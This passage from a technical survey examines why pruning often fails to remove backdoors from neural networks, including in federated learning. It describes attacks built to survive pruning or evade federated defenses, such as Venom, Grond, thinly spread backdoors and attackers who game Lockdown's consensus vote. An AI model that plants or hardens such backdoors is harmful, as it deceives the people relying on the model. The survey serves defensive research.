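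Cutting a single weight may also work. Suppose that $h_2 = \phi(2b + 3t)$, where $b$ is 1 if the image has the features of class B and $t$ is 1 if it has the trigger. Deleting the weight on $t$ returns triggered images of A to a margin of −2 and leaves clean images of B at +2. Suppose instead that $h_2 = \phi(2b)$, and that the trigger imitates the features of class B so strongly that $b$ rises to 1.5. Then $h_2$ has only one incoming weight, and deleting it has the same effect as deleting the neuron. Pruning single weights can therefore separate the two tasks only if the trigger reaches the shared neuron through its own weights.

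### Attacks that force the overlap

Liu and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker who controls training and expects pruning can make a network handle clean and triggered inputs with the same small group of neurons in its last convolutional layer. The layer's other neurons act as decoys. They are dormant on both kinds of input, so a defender who prunes the least active neurons first removes them without changing the network's behaviour. The active neurons made up about 16% of the layer in the face recognition network, 15% in the speech network and 3% in the traffic sign network.

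This weakened the attack only slightly. Before any pruning, it succeeded as often as the ordinary attack on faces and speech, and 90% of the time instead of 99% on traffic signs. Pruning had worked well against the ordinary attacks but failed against this one on all three networks. On faces, clean accuracy was already below 23% by the time the attack success rate (ASR) fell. On speech, the two fell together, and pruning until the ASR reached 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack. On traffic signs, accuracy fell while the ASR stayed high.

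These results are better evidence that the backdoor and clean inputs share neurons than a single failed attempt at pruning would be, because pruning had removed the backdoors from networks with the same designs and triggers when the attacker trained them in the ordinary way. They don't rule out a better choice of neurons to prune, since Liu and colleagues pruned in only one order.

According to Liu and colleagues, one neuron can serve both clean inputs and the backdoor without mixing them up because the usual activation function, ReLU, has no upper limit. A network can therefore encode a backdoor in how strongly a neuron is active. In the example, 2 is a normal value of $h_2$ for class B, while 3 is enough to outweigh the evidence for A. They add that a backdoor could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate. If a trigger lowered $h_1$ from 2 to 0, the evidence for class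 A would disappear without any unusual activity. Pruning $h_1$ would then remove the same evidence from every clean image of A.

This kind of attack can work without fixed decoys. In *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe Venom, an addition to existing attacks that makes triggered images follow the path of clean ones through the network. Venom selects ten neurons in the last convolutional layer that matter for recognizing the target class, preferring those that also matter for other classes. It then trains the network so that triggered images produce nearly the same activations in those neurons as clean images of the target class.

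Zhao and colleagues added Venom to eight attacks on VGG-19, an image network trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives average clean accuracy, then average ASR, both in percent. BNP is a pruning method based on the pre-activation values that Zheng and colleagues studied.

| Defense | Original attacks | With Venom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 / 93.9 | 89.2 / 94.4 |
| Fine-pruning | 90.2 / 43.1 | 90.6 / 78.8 |
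| BNP | 86.7 / 77.5 | 80.9 / 82.5 |
| CLP | 86.1 / 55.2 | 84.8 / 55.1 |

Venom helped most against fine-pruning, which ranks neurons by their activity on clean inputs. TrojanNN, one of the eight attacks, computes its trigger from a neural network. Pruning 60% of the layer eliminated the original TrojanNN backdoor, but with Venom added, the attack success rate was still near 100% after 90% of the layer was pruned.

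Venom made no difference to the average ASR after CLP, perhaps because CLP relies on weights and Venom disguises only activations. Individual results varied widely, however. CLP removed the BadNets backdoor with Venom, leaving an ASR of 3.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 90.1% to 73.1%. Such a loss is expected when clean inputs and the backdoor share neurons. CLP also removed the IAD backdoor with Venom, leaving an ASR of 3.9%, and accuracy fell by less than four points. So that network had a pruning mask that removed the backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy, despite training meant to prevent this. The comparison did not include ANP or RNP.

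Another test casts some doubt on the explanation for Venom's success. Zhao and colleagues score an attack's survival by combining the remaining ASR with clean accuracy, and Venom raised the average score across eight defenses from 41.1 to 69.7. When they replaced the ten selected neurons with ten random ones from the same layer, the score was still about 59, so most of the gain didn't depend on choosing the neurons that matter most to the target class. They also found that, on the ten selected neurons, activations for triggered images in a network with Venom closely matched those for clean images in a clean network. But Venom trains those neurons to match, so this result confirms that the training worked without showing that the backdoor depends on them.

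### Active, responsive or necessary

A neuron can be active on both clean and triggered inputs without being necessary for either. To show that a part of a network is shared, an experimenter has to remove it, or keep it and remove the rest, and measure clean accuracy and the attack success rate each time.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Functional Fusion*, did this for a small add-on to a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors. The add-on leaves the transformer unchanged, but reads its intermediate values and inserts extra vectors, called prompts, into the sequence. In their scenario, an attacker publishes the add-on as a way to improve accuracy. It does raise clean accuracy from 86.16% to 91.44%, but it also contains a backdoor with an ASR of 100%.

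About 94.5% of the add-on's weights were close to zero. Liu, Zhao and colleagues split the rest into a core, made up of the largest 5%, and a periphery, then tested each group alone.

| Weights kept | Share of the add-on | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 91.44% | 100% |
| Core only | 0.27% | 91.10% | 100% |
| Periphery only | 5.24% | 86.40% | 1.52% |
| None (original transformer) | 0% | 86.16% | 0% |

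The core therefore carries the whole backdoor and nearly all of the accuracy gain. This was measured directly, but only for the core's weights as a group. Some of them might serve only the backdoor and others only the ordinary task, in which case a finer mask could still separate them.

To rule this out, Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained the add-on for one more pass on triggered images with random labels. The ASR fell to 0% and clean accuracy to 2.52%, which they take as proof that the two functions are inseparable. This is weak evidence, because training on random labels would damage most networks. The transformer also reaches 86.16% with no add-on, so the retrained add-on must have been actively disrupting it. By their own figures, a defender who cuts the core or discards the whole add-on removes the backdoor and loses about five points of accuracy, which is less than the collapse in performance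 they describe for removing the core. The loss exceeds a four-point tolerance, but many users would accept it.

*DF-LoGiT* (2026) shows the opposite case, in which backdoor neurons are active on clean inputs but may not be necessary for them. The attack builds a backdoor into a vision transformer by storing a signal in a reserved position of one of its internal vectors. Pruning the least active neurons first therefore doesn't start with the neurons that read and write this signal. Pruning 3.49% of the hidden neurons lowered clean accuracy from 78.88% to 74.36%. Pruning 7% lowered it to 57.26%, and the attack success rate still hadn't fallen meaningfully.

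The numbers resemble those for the pruning-aware attack, but the likely cause is different. A backdoor with its own reserved position seems more like a separate mechanism than a shared one. Cutting the right neurons might remove it with little harm to performance on clean inputs. If so, the defense failed because it ranked the neurons poorly. The experiment also shows that some networks tolerate little pruning. Unlike the convolutional networks of 2018, this transformer lost over four points when the first few percent of its neurons were pruned.

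### Sharing without an attack on the defense

Clean inputs and the backdoor may share neurons even if the attacker doesn't aim for this. In several studies, pruning failed against backdoors that came from poisoned data alone, with no training step designed to defeat pruning. The evidence for shared neurons is mostly weaker in these cases, because only one of the studies looked at how individual neurons respond to the trigger. The others infer sharing from the failure of pruning or from the nature of the task.

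Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) did look at this in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*. They trained a network with five layers of 512 neurons to tell attacks from normal traffic, using summaries of network connections. The trigger was a small variation in the packets' time-to-live value, a counter that normally stays constant within a connection. Attack traffic with this variation passed as normal at least 99.8% of the time.

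Pruning the least active neurons did not remove the backdoor, whether Bachl and colleagues pruned all the layers, only the first or only the last. To find out why, they ranked neurons by how often they were active instead of how strongly, checked whether a training technique called dropout was responsible, and reversed the backdoor so that normal traffic looked like an attack, but pruning still failed.

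Bachl and colleagues next calculated how closely each neuron's activity correlated with the presence of the trigger. Many correlations were well between 0 and 1, and the neurons pruned first didn't have especially high ones. If backdoor neurons were separate from ordinary ones, the correlations should be near 0 or near 1, and the neurons pruned first should have the high values. The researchers conclude that most neurons serve both tasks.

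This measures which neurons respond to the trigger, not which ones the backdoor needs. In a network with two classes, some neurons will almost unavoidably respond to both clean inputs and the trigger. The backdoor works by making the network classify traffic as normal, so neurons near the output that signal normal traffic will respond to the trigger even if the backdoor starts with a separate neuron near the input. Consistent with this, when Bachl and colleagues combined pruning with further training, only pruning in the first layer visibly weakened the backdoor. They attribute this to the simplicity of the trigger.

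*Temporal Poisoning* says pruning fails against the clean-label backdoor in spiking networks because the backdoor shares neurons with clean inputs, and it attributes this sharing to the attacker never touching the weights. That reason is not enough, because an ordinary BadNets attacker can also work through the data alone, and Liu and colleagues found separate backdoor neurons in networks trained on data with wrong labels. If the neurons are shared, the clean labels must be the reason. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned sample also has the real features of the target class, so the network may learn the trigger as an addition to them. Pruning the same spiking networks after a wrong-label attack would test this.

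Another result in the same paper fits the idea that the backdoor lies in activity levels rather than dormant neurons. The trigger changes only the timing of the events that a motion-sensitive camera records, for example by squeezing them into one short burst. In a convolutional spiking network trained on handwritten digits, pruning had no effect on the ASR. Yet a detector that examined average firing rates in the same layer found all the poisoned training samples for two kinds of trigger, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Clean and triggered digits produce clearly different activity in that layer, but the backdoor doesn't depend on the neurons that are quietest on clean inputs. The experiment doesn't show whether pruning the neurons that differ most would remove the backdoor without losing too much accuracy on clean inputs.

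Pruning was even less effective in Feng and Li's (2023) *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web*. They studied networks that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, and poisoned only unlabelled images of the target class. Pruning 90% of the neurons and then fine-tuning did not significantly reduce the attack success rate (ASR). With 99% pruned, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was down to 80%, but the ASR was still 62%. On a dataset of house numbers, the ASR rose at 99%, possibly because the weakened network was easier to push towards the target class.

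The trigger's design may explain this. Feng and Li designed it so that poisoned images would affect training in the same way as genuine images of the target class. They note that it resembles adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that can make even a clean network misclassify it. The trigger may imitate features of the target class, like the trigger that raises $b$ in the example. If it does, a mask over single weights wouldn't separate the backdoor from the ordinary task either. But Feng and Li didn't measure which neurons or features the backdoor uses, so this explanation remains a guess.

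Some backdoors need part of the network's ordinary computation. Most attacks send every triggered image to one target class, so the network can ignore the rest of the image. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, studied attacks in which one trigger sends different classes to different targets. The network must then recognize which group of classes an image came from before it can choose the wrong answer. The researchers tested six defenses, including fine-pruning, on CIFAR-10 with a small white square as the trigger. With a single target class, the defenses reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.4% to less than 12.1%. With several target classes, none worked reliably, and the ASR stayed above 70% in half of the settings.

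Pruning may still remove such a backdoor without destroying the network's ability to recognize classes. The network could recognize the class with shared neurons and use a few separate ones to change the answer when the trigger appears, and cutting those separate neurons would be enough. The speech backdoor that Liu and colleagues tested in 2018 depended on recognizing the class, since it made the network report each spoken digit as the next one up, and pruning worked well against its ordinary version.

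### Cutting the trigger's route

Bachl and colleagues had more success with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and ends at a leaf that holds the answer. Each input reaches exactly one leaf per tree, so a leaf can't encode a backdoor in how strongly it responds. The researchers removed the leaves that clean traffic used least. On one dataset, this brought the backdoor's success close to zero while overall accuracy stayed above 99%, even with 90% of the leaves gone.

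On the other dataset, the backdoor still worked about 30% of the time. Bachl and colleagues attribute the difference to ordinary connections with a varying time-to-live value, of which the first dataset had only 7 and the second had 965. Some clean traffic therefore used the same leaves as the trigger. The same overlap in input features makes single-weight pruning fail in the three-neuron example.

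Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, tried cutting the trigger's route through a neural network that also classifies network connections as malicious or normal, using 121 input features. The trigger set the highest time-to-live value in a connection to 66, while clean traffic only had values from 62 to 64.

An active path is a chain of weights that runs from an input feature to the output through neurons that are active on the input in question. With ReLU, the network's response to any one input $x$ is a sum of contributions from its features,

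$$\phi_j = \beta_j x_j,$$

where $\beta_j$ combines the weights along all the active paths from feature $j$. Høyheim and colleagues calculated these contributions for every connection that the network called normal and grouped similar ones together. Nearly all the triggered connections fell into one group, and the time-to-live feature was what most distinguished it from the rest. They then deleted weights from that feature into the first hidden layer, choosing those on paths that the triggered group often used.

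Before the repair, the network correctly identified 5.19% of malicious connections that had the trigger. Afterwards it identified 90.91%, the same share as for malicious connections without the trigger, and its overall accuracy on clean inputs was virtually unchanged. For a second backdoor, which used two time-to-live features, the repair raised correct identification of triggered attacks from 0% to 90.48%.

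The repair leaves the neurons in place, so it can work even when clean traffic needs them. Høyheim and colleagues mention that clean and triggered traffic might use all the same paths, which is why they considered only the frequent ones. Their result makes it plausible that some mask over individual weights would have worked acceptably on the earlier intrusion-detection network, even though pruning whole neurons failed. But this isn't certain, because the two studies used different data and networks.

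The method also needs data that already contains the trigger, which defenders usually lack. A person must then judge whether the suspicious feature is a backdoor or a legitimate signal, and the researchers tested the method on a single dataset with backdoors they had planted themselves. Most importantly, the trigger used time-to-live values, which the classifier hardly needed for clean traffic. In images, the trigger and the clean content rarely use such separate inputs. A defender could cut the weights from one bright corner pixel, but a trigger that warps the whole picture uses the same pixels as the clean content.

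## When poisoned weights look like benign ones in federated learning

A backdoor with its own neurons can still survive pruning if the defender can't distinguish them from the rest. In *Lockdown*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported this problem in federated learning, which trains one model on data held by many separate parties. They called the problem the poison-coupling effect and proposed a different way of training to avoid it.

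### Training on data the server can't see

Each party, or client, might be a hospital or someone's phone. In each round, a server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data and sends back the result, and the server averages the changes. If there are $M$ clients, $w_t$ are the shared weights in round $t$, and $w_{i,t}$ are client $i$'s weights after training, the standard rule, FedAvg, is

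$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(w_{i,t} - w_t\big).$$

The server never sees the clients' data, so it can't check that data for triggers. A malicious client can poison its own examples and otherwise follow the rules. It can also enlarge the changes it sends, so that they count for more in the average.

In federated learning, pruning also reduces computation and communication, which helps because clients often have limited resources, as the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) points out. But most pruning scores require clean inputs, and the server may have none. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, therefore asked the clients to do the scoring. In one version, each client ranks the channels of the last convolutional layer by their activity on its own data, and the server averages the rankings. In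 the other, each client votes to keep or prune each channel. The server then prunes channels in the resulting order until accuracy starts to drop.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues tested pruning on handwritten digits with ten clients, one of them malicious, and 18 combinations of true digit and target digit. Pruning lowered the attack success rate below 10% in five cases with averaged rankings and in seven with votes. In every other case, the rate stayed above 97%. They attribute the failures to neurons that serve both clean inputs and the backdoor.

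Two of the paper's cases don't fit that explanation. When the attacker wanted a 9 read as a 4, or a 1 read as a 9, pruning by averaged rankings left the ASR at 99.9% or more. Pruning by votes cut almost the same number of channels from the same networks and lowered the ASR to 0.5% and 0.3%, while reducing accuracy by at most 3.5 points. Both networks therefore had a set of channels whose removal would disable the backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy, but pruning by averaged rankings didn't remove them. For the eleven networks on which both methods failed, the experiment can't show whether the cause was shared neurons or a poor ranking.

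The server then removed many of the surviving backdoors by setting to zero any weight in the pruned layer that was far from the layer's average. In one network with a one-pixel trigger, pruning 22 channels had left the ASR at 98.7%. Zeroing 131 individual weights lowered it to 0.4% and reduced accuracy by 0.1 points. That backdoor depended on weights with values far from the average, perhaps because the attacker in these experiments enlarged its updates.

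### One pruning rule, two networks

Huang and colleagues found a federated backdoor without such conspicuous values. They compared two versions of ResNet-9, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor. They trained one centrally, with all the data in one place, and the other with FedAvg. They then applied channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP) to both, which cuts channels with unusually high Lipschitz bounds.

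CLP worked much less well on the federated network. The ASR fell to about 30% only after heavy pruning, which also reduced clean accuracy by about 35%. In the last convolutional layer, the channels' Lipschitz bounds and weight sizes both spanned a narrower range in the federated network than in the central one, so CLP had few outliers to find. Lowering its threshold made it prune more channels, but not mainly the poisoned ones.

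Huang and colleagues call this lack of a substantial statistical difference between backdoor and benign parameters the poison-coupling effect. They conclude that accurately identifying the poisoned parameters after federated training has finished is hard, and perhaps impossible.

### Hidden channels or shared channels

Overlapping scores don't show that the backdoor and the clean task share channels, although the word "coupling" implies it. Suppose a layer has 100 channels, and five of them carry a backdoor and do nothing for clean inputs. If a score contains no information about which five they are, the defender has to cut about 80 channels to remove four of them on average. Clean accuracy would collapse long before that, although cutting only the five would not reduce it at all. The large loss of accuracy under CLP is therefore what we would expect whether the backdoor shares channels with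 the clean task or uses separate ones that the score can't identify.

Pruning the channels in order of their trigger-activated change would help separate the two explanations, but Huang and colleagues didn't report such a test.

Their comparison also covers only one architecture, one dataset and one attack. They don't say how much of the central network's training data they poisoned, so the two backdoors may have differed in strength. CLP also failed to remove BadNets from the centrally trained network of Xu, Liu and colleagues, so its problems aren't limited to federated models.

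Pruning can also work well in federated learning. *FLAIN* (2024) found that pruning a fully connected layer was among the better defenses on most datasets when all clients had similar data. The poison-coupling effect therefore occurs in some federated models under some scores, and it is unclear how common it is.

Huang and colleagues don't explain why averaging would produce the effect. Averaging may dilute each malicious client's changes, so that a large change to one channel fades while small changes to many channels survive. Or it may make all channels more alike, whether or not anyone has poisoned them. The diagnosis compares only poisoned networks, but a federated network trained only on clean data would help to decide between these explanations. If the second is right, that network should show the same narrow range.

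In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a fine-tuning defense designed for centrally trained models often destroyed federated ones. They suggest that either the method is very sensitive to its settings or federated training produces a fundamentally different kind of solution. Limiting the size of the gradients used in fine-tuning solved the problem, which makes sensitivity to settings a plausible explanation but doesn't rule out the other one.

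Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, swapped layers between a clean and a poisoned copy of a five-layer network. Moving one layer from the poisoned copy into the clean one was enough to make the backdoor work. So a malicious client's backdoor can depend on only part of the network, even if its individual weights don't stand out.

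### Giving each client only some of the weights

Huang and colleagues' remedy, Lockdown, adds information that a defender with only a finished model lacks, namely which clients use which weights. Each client $i$ has a mask $m_i$ that allows it to train only a quarter of the network. All clients begin with the same random mask. If $f_i$ is the error on client $i$'s data, its gradient $\nabla f_i$ measures how the error changes with each weight, and $\eta$ is the step size, each step of training is

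$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\, m_i \odot \nabla f_i(w_i).$$

Weights outside the mask stay as they are, so a malicious client can't poison the whole network.

Each client gradually adapts its mask to its own data. After training in each round, it drops the weights in its mask that are closest to zero. Before training in the next round, it adds the same number of weights from outside the mask, choosing those with the largest gradients because changing them would reduce its error fastest. A client with poisoned data should therefore pick up weights that help it recognize the trigger, which clients with clean data have no reason to choose.

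After the last round, the server counts how many masks contain each weight. It keeps weight $j$ only if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} [m_i]_j \ge \theta,$$

and sets the others to zero. Huang and colleagues call this consensus fusion. With 40 clients they set $\theta$ to 20. If 31 clients have a certain weight in their masks, the server keeps it. If only four have another weight, the server cuts it, even if the two weights are the same size. The vote also clears away weights that few or no clients trained.

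In the main experiment, four of the 40 clients were malicious and poisoned half of their images. Training ran for 200 rounds on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9. The researchers either divided the images evenly (IID) or gave clients different mixtures of classes (non-IID). They compared Lockdown with two defenses that act on the clients' updates. Krum uses only the update closest to its neighbours, and RLR reverses the change to a weight when too few clients agree on its direction. Each cell gives clean accuracy, ASR and robust accuracy (the share of triggered images that the network classifies correctly), in percent.

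| Defense | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 91.0 / 66.1 / 32.9 | 88.8 / 86.4 / 13.0 |
| RLR | 86.3 / 4.3 / 81.7 | 72.9 / 29.5 / 51.4 |
| Krum | 76.4 / 4.3 / 73.9 | 43.4 / 11.1 / 39.3 |
| Lockdown | 90.1 / 7.1 / 83.7 | 86.1 / 3.4 / 82.2 |

Lockdown reduced clean accuracy by 0.9 points in the IID setting and by 2.7 points in the non-IID setting, where clients had different mixtures of classes. With Lockdown, the model also classified most triggered images correctly. Krum and RLR had slightly lower attack success rates than Lockdown in the IID setting, but lost much more accuracy in the non-IID setting.

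Heavier poisoning made Lockdown work better. In the non-IID setting, the ASR was 7.6% when attackers poisoned 5% of their images and 3.3% when they poisoned 80%. Huang and colleagues explain that more poison makes the attackers' masks differ more from everyone else's, so the vote can remove their weights more easily.

Tests with parts of the method switched off support this account. When clients had to keep their initial masks, so that the vote had no differences to use, the ASR was 49.4% in the IID setting and 85.3% in the non-IID setting. In the IID setting, the ASR also rose with the share of weights that each client's mask let it train, from 3.0% at a tenth to 10.9% at half and 61.1% at 80%.

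Surprisingly little searching was enough to weaken the backdoor. By default, the search formula lets each client replace about 1% of the network's weights over the 200 rounds. When clients could replace only a tenth as many, the ASR still fell to 5.2% and 8.5% in the two settings. The masks could then differ in only a tiny share of the network, yet removing the weights that most clients didn't share disabled most of the backdoor, which had apparently come to depend on very few weights.

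A visualization of one trained network is consistent with this. In its last convolutional layer, one filter had large weights within an attacker's mask but not within a benign client's mask. That filter contributed most to the output for "horse", the attacker's target class.

These results show that Lockdown can produce networks with an acceptable mask, but not whether the ordinary federated network had one, because Lockdown changes where the backdoor forms.

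### Attackers who exploit the vote

The vote relies on malicious clients adapting their masks honestly. Huang and colleagues tested attackers who kept the initial mask throughout training, and the ASR rose to 63.5% in the IID setting and 86.3% in the non-IID setting, about as high as with no defense. The attack probably works because clients search so little. They all start with the same mask and replace at most about 4% of it, so an attacker who keeps the initial mask uses weights that most benign clients also keep.

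This attack stopped working when every client was made to search much more widely. The attack success rate fell to 3.5% in the IID setting and 4.6% in the non-IID setting, with clean accuracies of 88.5% and 85.7%. The benign clients had moved away from the initial mask, which left the attackers' weights in the minority.

Lockdown did not stop attackers who knew in advance which weights would survive the vote and changed only those. In the IID setting, the attack success rate was 44.7% and clean accuracy was 89.3%. Huang and colleagues consider such an attack difficult because it requires information from the server or the other clients' masks.

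This attack is better evidence of overlap between the two tasks than the narrow range of channel scores, because it shows that a backdoor can work using only weights that at least half the clients have kept for training. Clean inputs may not need every one of those weights, since a client may keep a weight that matters little. Either way, a vote on which weights clients use can't remove a backdoor made entirely of widely used weights.

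Huang and colleagues also tested an attack that enlarges malicious updates. When they combined Lockdown with a limit on the size of each update, the ASR was 3.2%. They don't claim that Lockdown would withstand every attacker who controls its own training and knows the defense.

### When benign clients disagree

Other researchers have had worse results with Lockdown. In *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024) tested it using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, four of them malicious. Against BadNets, Lockdown left an ASR of 72.7% when attackers poisoned 30% of their data and 47.0% when they poisoned 50%. The average ASR over three attacks was 55.7%, compared with almost 100% without a defense.

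They also tested a larger system of 100 clients, in which the server picked 20 at random for each round. Lockdown had no effect there, with an ASR of 99.99% for both attacks tested. This matters in practice because a system with many phones can't rely on all of them taking part in every round.

The researchers who ran these tests were presenting a competing defense and may have tuned Lockdown less carefully than its inventors did. They also used a larger network and twice the proportion of attackers. But Huang and colleagues had reported a low ASR with 20% of clients malicious, so the higher proportion of attackers alone doesn't explain the difference. In both sets of results, Lockdown performed better with heavier poisoning.

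A more basic difficulty is that benign clients may need different weights. *DoBlock* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave clients digits from four sources, including handwriting and photographs of house numbers. Lockdown lowered the average ASR from 99.4% to 32.1%, but it also lowered average clean accuracy from 82.0% to 53.6%. On the house numbers, accuracy was only 50.6% and the ASR was still 71.8%.

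The vote treats a weight as suspect if few clients use it, but a benign weight may also be rare because only a few clients have the kind of data it helps with. Huang and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in their non-IID experiments and attributed the extra loss of accuracy to the vote discarding more benign weights. A lower threshold would keep more of the weights that unusual clients need, but also more of the attackers' weights.

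### Looking for malicious clients first

Xu, Zhang and Hu adopt the term "poison-coupling effect" but apply it to the models that clients send to the server. Malicious clients train on clean data as well as poisoned data, so their updates can be close to benign ones in size and direction. A server that filters out clients with unusual updates may miss the malicious ones.

The paper also says that backdoor parameters may overlap with those for the ordinary task, and that backdoor parameters are largely inactive on clean inputs. Overlap would mean that pruning harms performance on the ordinary task, whereas inactivity would make pruning easier. The paper doesn't measure the overlap, but its defense relies on the inactivity.

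The MASA defense trains each client's model in reverse on clean images, as in the first step of reconstructive neuron pruning, and adds up the error along the way. Poisoned models deteriorate faster, so the server excludes clients whose total error is far above the median. On CIFAR-10 with evenly divided data, MASA held the average ASR of three attacks to 0.9%, and clean accuracy without an attack was 91.2%, compared with 91.4% for FedAvg. So models with weights of similar size can still behave differently when a defender disturbs them. The server needs clean images, equal to 1% of the training data in the experiments, and must be able to examine each client's model before averaging.

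MASA excludes clients and doesn't search for backdoor weights in a finished model. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) starts from the next stage, when the server has identified the malicious clients but the shared model still contains their backdoor. FedUP also assumes that most clients are benign.

The server averages the benign clients' latest models, averages the malicious clients' models, and squares the difference between the two averages for each weight. It then scales the squared difference by the weight's value in the shared model, so large weights that differ between the two groups rank highest. It prunes the highest-ranked weights from the benign average, and the remaining clients train the pruned model for a few more rounds.

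In tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where 30% to 45% of clients were malicious, FedUP pruned 3% to 12% of the weights. The model's accuracy on the attackers' data, measured against the attackers' labels, fell from 73–93% to 2–5%, while its accuracy on the test set fell by at most two percentage points. FedUP needed one to three rounds of further training, whereas retraining from scratch took 23 to 56 rounds.

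In the Lockdown paper, Huang and colleagues call a protective mechanism during the clients' training "necessary" for removing a federated backdoor. FedUP's results count against that, because it removed backdoors from models trained in the ordinary way. These results suggest that a large part of the difficulty is finding the right weights, and that this is much easier when the malicious clients are known.

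Comparisons with simpler methods support this. Excluding the malicious clients and training for ten more rounds without pruning weakened the backdoor but didn't eliminate it. Cutting the same share of weights at random before the ten rounds also failed to eliminate it. Cutting the largest weights in the malicious models did remove the backdoor, but accuracy took eight to ten rounds to recover and sometimes didn't recover fully, evidently because many of those weights mattered to benign clients too. Choosing weights on which malicious and benign clients disagreed avoided much of that damage.

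But FedUP doesn't isolate the effect of pruning. It applies the mask to an average that already leaves out the attackers' latest models, and Romandini and colleagues report results only after additional training. The backdoor might have survived the pruning and disappeared during that training. Random pruning followed by training did worse, so the choice of weights clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show that an acceptable mask would have removed the backdoor by itself.

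The weights of benign and malicious clients also continued to overlap somewhat. Romandini and colleagues pruned 10% to 12% of the weights when clients had similar data, but only 3% to 5% when clients had different mixtures of data, because the two groups' changes were then harder to separate and heavier pruning would have removed more benign knowledge.

FedUP's main assumption is also the hardest to satisfy when malicious updates resemble benign ones. Fenaux and colleagues describe the attacker's choice in terms of the distance $\delta$ between the expected benign update $u_b$ and the expected malicious update $u_m$:

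$$\delta = \big\|\mathbb{E}[u_b] - \mathbb{E}[u_m]\big\|_2.$$

A large $\delta$ makes malicious clients easier to detect. A small $\delta$ helps them avoid detection, but according to Fenaux and colleagues it also produces a weaker backdoor, which fine-tuning on clean data can remove with less damage. They broke 13 existing defenses with at most four malicious clients out of 20 by tailoring attacks to each defense's gaps. They also combined defenses against large deviations with fine-tuning, and the three best combinations withstood every attack they tried, even when the attacker could see all the benign updates.

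Small deviations from benign weights would make pruning harder but fine-tuning easier. Pruning has to pick out the backdoor weights, and small changes may leave no outliers to find. Fine-tuning can adjust all the weights at once without knowing which ones the attacker changed, but the server needs clean data. In one of Fenaux and colleagues' experiments, the server used 2,000 images, 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

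## Backdoors spread thinly across the network

An attacker who controls training can spread a backdoor across many neurons, so that each contributes only a little and none stands out. Pruning the most suspicious neurons then removes very little of the backdoor. The best evidence for this comes from a measurement available to experimenters but not to real defenders.

### What the trigger reveals about earlier attacks

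The trigger-activated change (TAC) measures how much the trigger changes a neuron's output on average. Computing it requires the trigger. Once TAC is computed, an experimenter can cut every neuron whose TAC exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold cuts more neurons, in descending order of TAC.

Xu, Liu and colleagues pruned the networks from ten of their twelve earlier attacks in this way. For each, they found a threshold at which the attack success rate (ASR) was low and clean accuracy was high, although they show this in graphs and don't define "low" or "high". Ordinary pruning had already removed the other two attacks, DFST and DFBA, with almost no loss of accuracy. All twelve networks therefore seem to have had an acceptable mask.

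Several of these attacks hide their triggers from people or make triggered images look ordinary in the network's internal layers, but still leave a few prominent neurons that pruning could remove.

The result also helps explain why pruning struggled against Narcissus and Adap-Blend. Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) removed Adap-Blend only with a 14-point loss of accuracy, while pruning by TAC removed the same attack with little harm. The loss therefore probably came from RNP cutting the wrong neurons, not from the backdoor using neurons the model needed.

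### The arithmetic of a thin backdoor

The last layer of an image network like ResNet-18 adds up weighted contributions from the neurons before it. Suppose that neuron $k$ contributes $c_k$ to the true class's lead over the attacker's target class, and that the trigger adds $b_k$ to the target's side. With a mask $m$, the network gives the attacker's answer when

$$\sum_k m_k b_k > \sum_k m_k c_k.$$

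Suppose 500 neurons each add 0.02 to the true class's score, for a total of 10. In a network with a concentrated backdoor, the trigger adds 5 to the target class's score through each of four of these neurons, for a total of 20. Pruning three of the four leaves the target class with 5 and the true class with 9.94, so the network classifies the triggered image correctly. The true class's lead on clean images barely changes.

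When a backdoor is spread evenly across a layer of 500 neurons, the trigger adds 0.04 to the attacker's class through each neuron, for a total score of 20. Each neuron also adds 0.02 to the true class, for a total of 10. Pruning three neurons lowers the scores to 19.88 and 9.94, and pruning half the layer lowers them to 10 and 5, so the network still predicts the attacker's class. No pruning mask works, because every neuron contributes twice as much to the attacker's class as to the true class.

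Spreading a backdoor thinly doesn't guarantee that pruning will fail. Real neurons won't all have the same ratio of $b_k$ to $c_k$, and a defender who knew the ratios could cut the neurons where it is highest. If most of the small contributions came from neurons that the network hardly uses on clean images, a defender could cut hundreds of them safely, as Liu and colleagues did in 2018 when they removed over two-thirds of a layer. A thin backdoor resists every mask only if it runs through neurons that the network also needs for clean images.

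### Grond

Xu, Liu and colleagues designed an attack, Grond, to avoid leaving prominent neurons. They assume that the attacker trains the model and supplies it to the user. During training, the attacker repeatedly finds and suppresses channels that have become prominent. The network still learns the backdoor, but the suppression spreads it across many weaker channels instead of a few strong ones.

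The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. It resembles features that networks associate with the target class. The attack is clean-label, so the attacker alters only images of that class. On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 5% means altering 2,500 images, half of the training images of birds, the target class.

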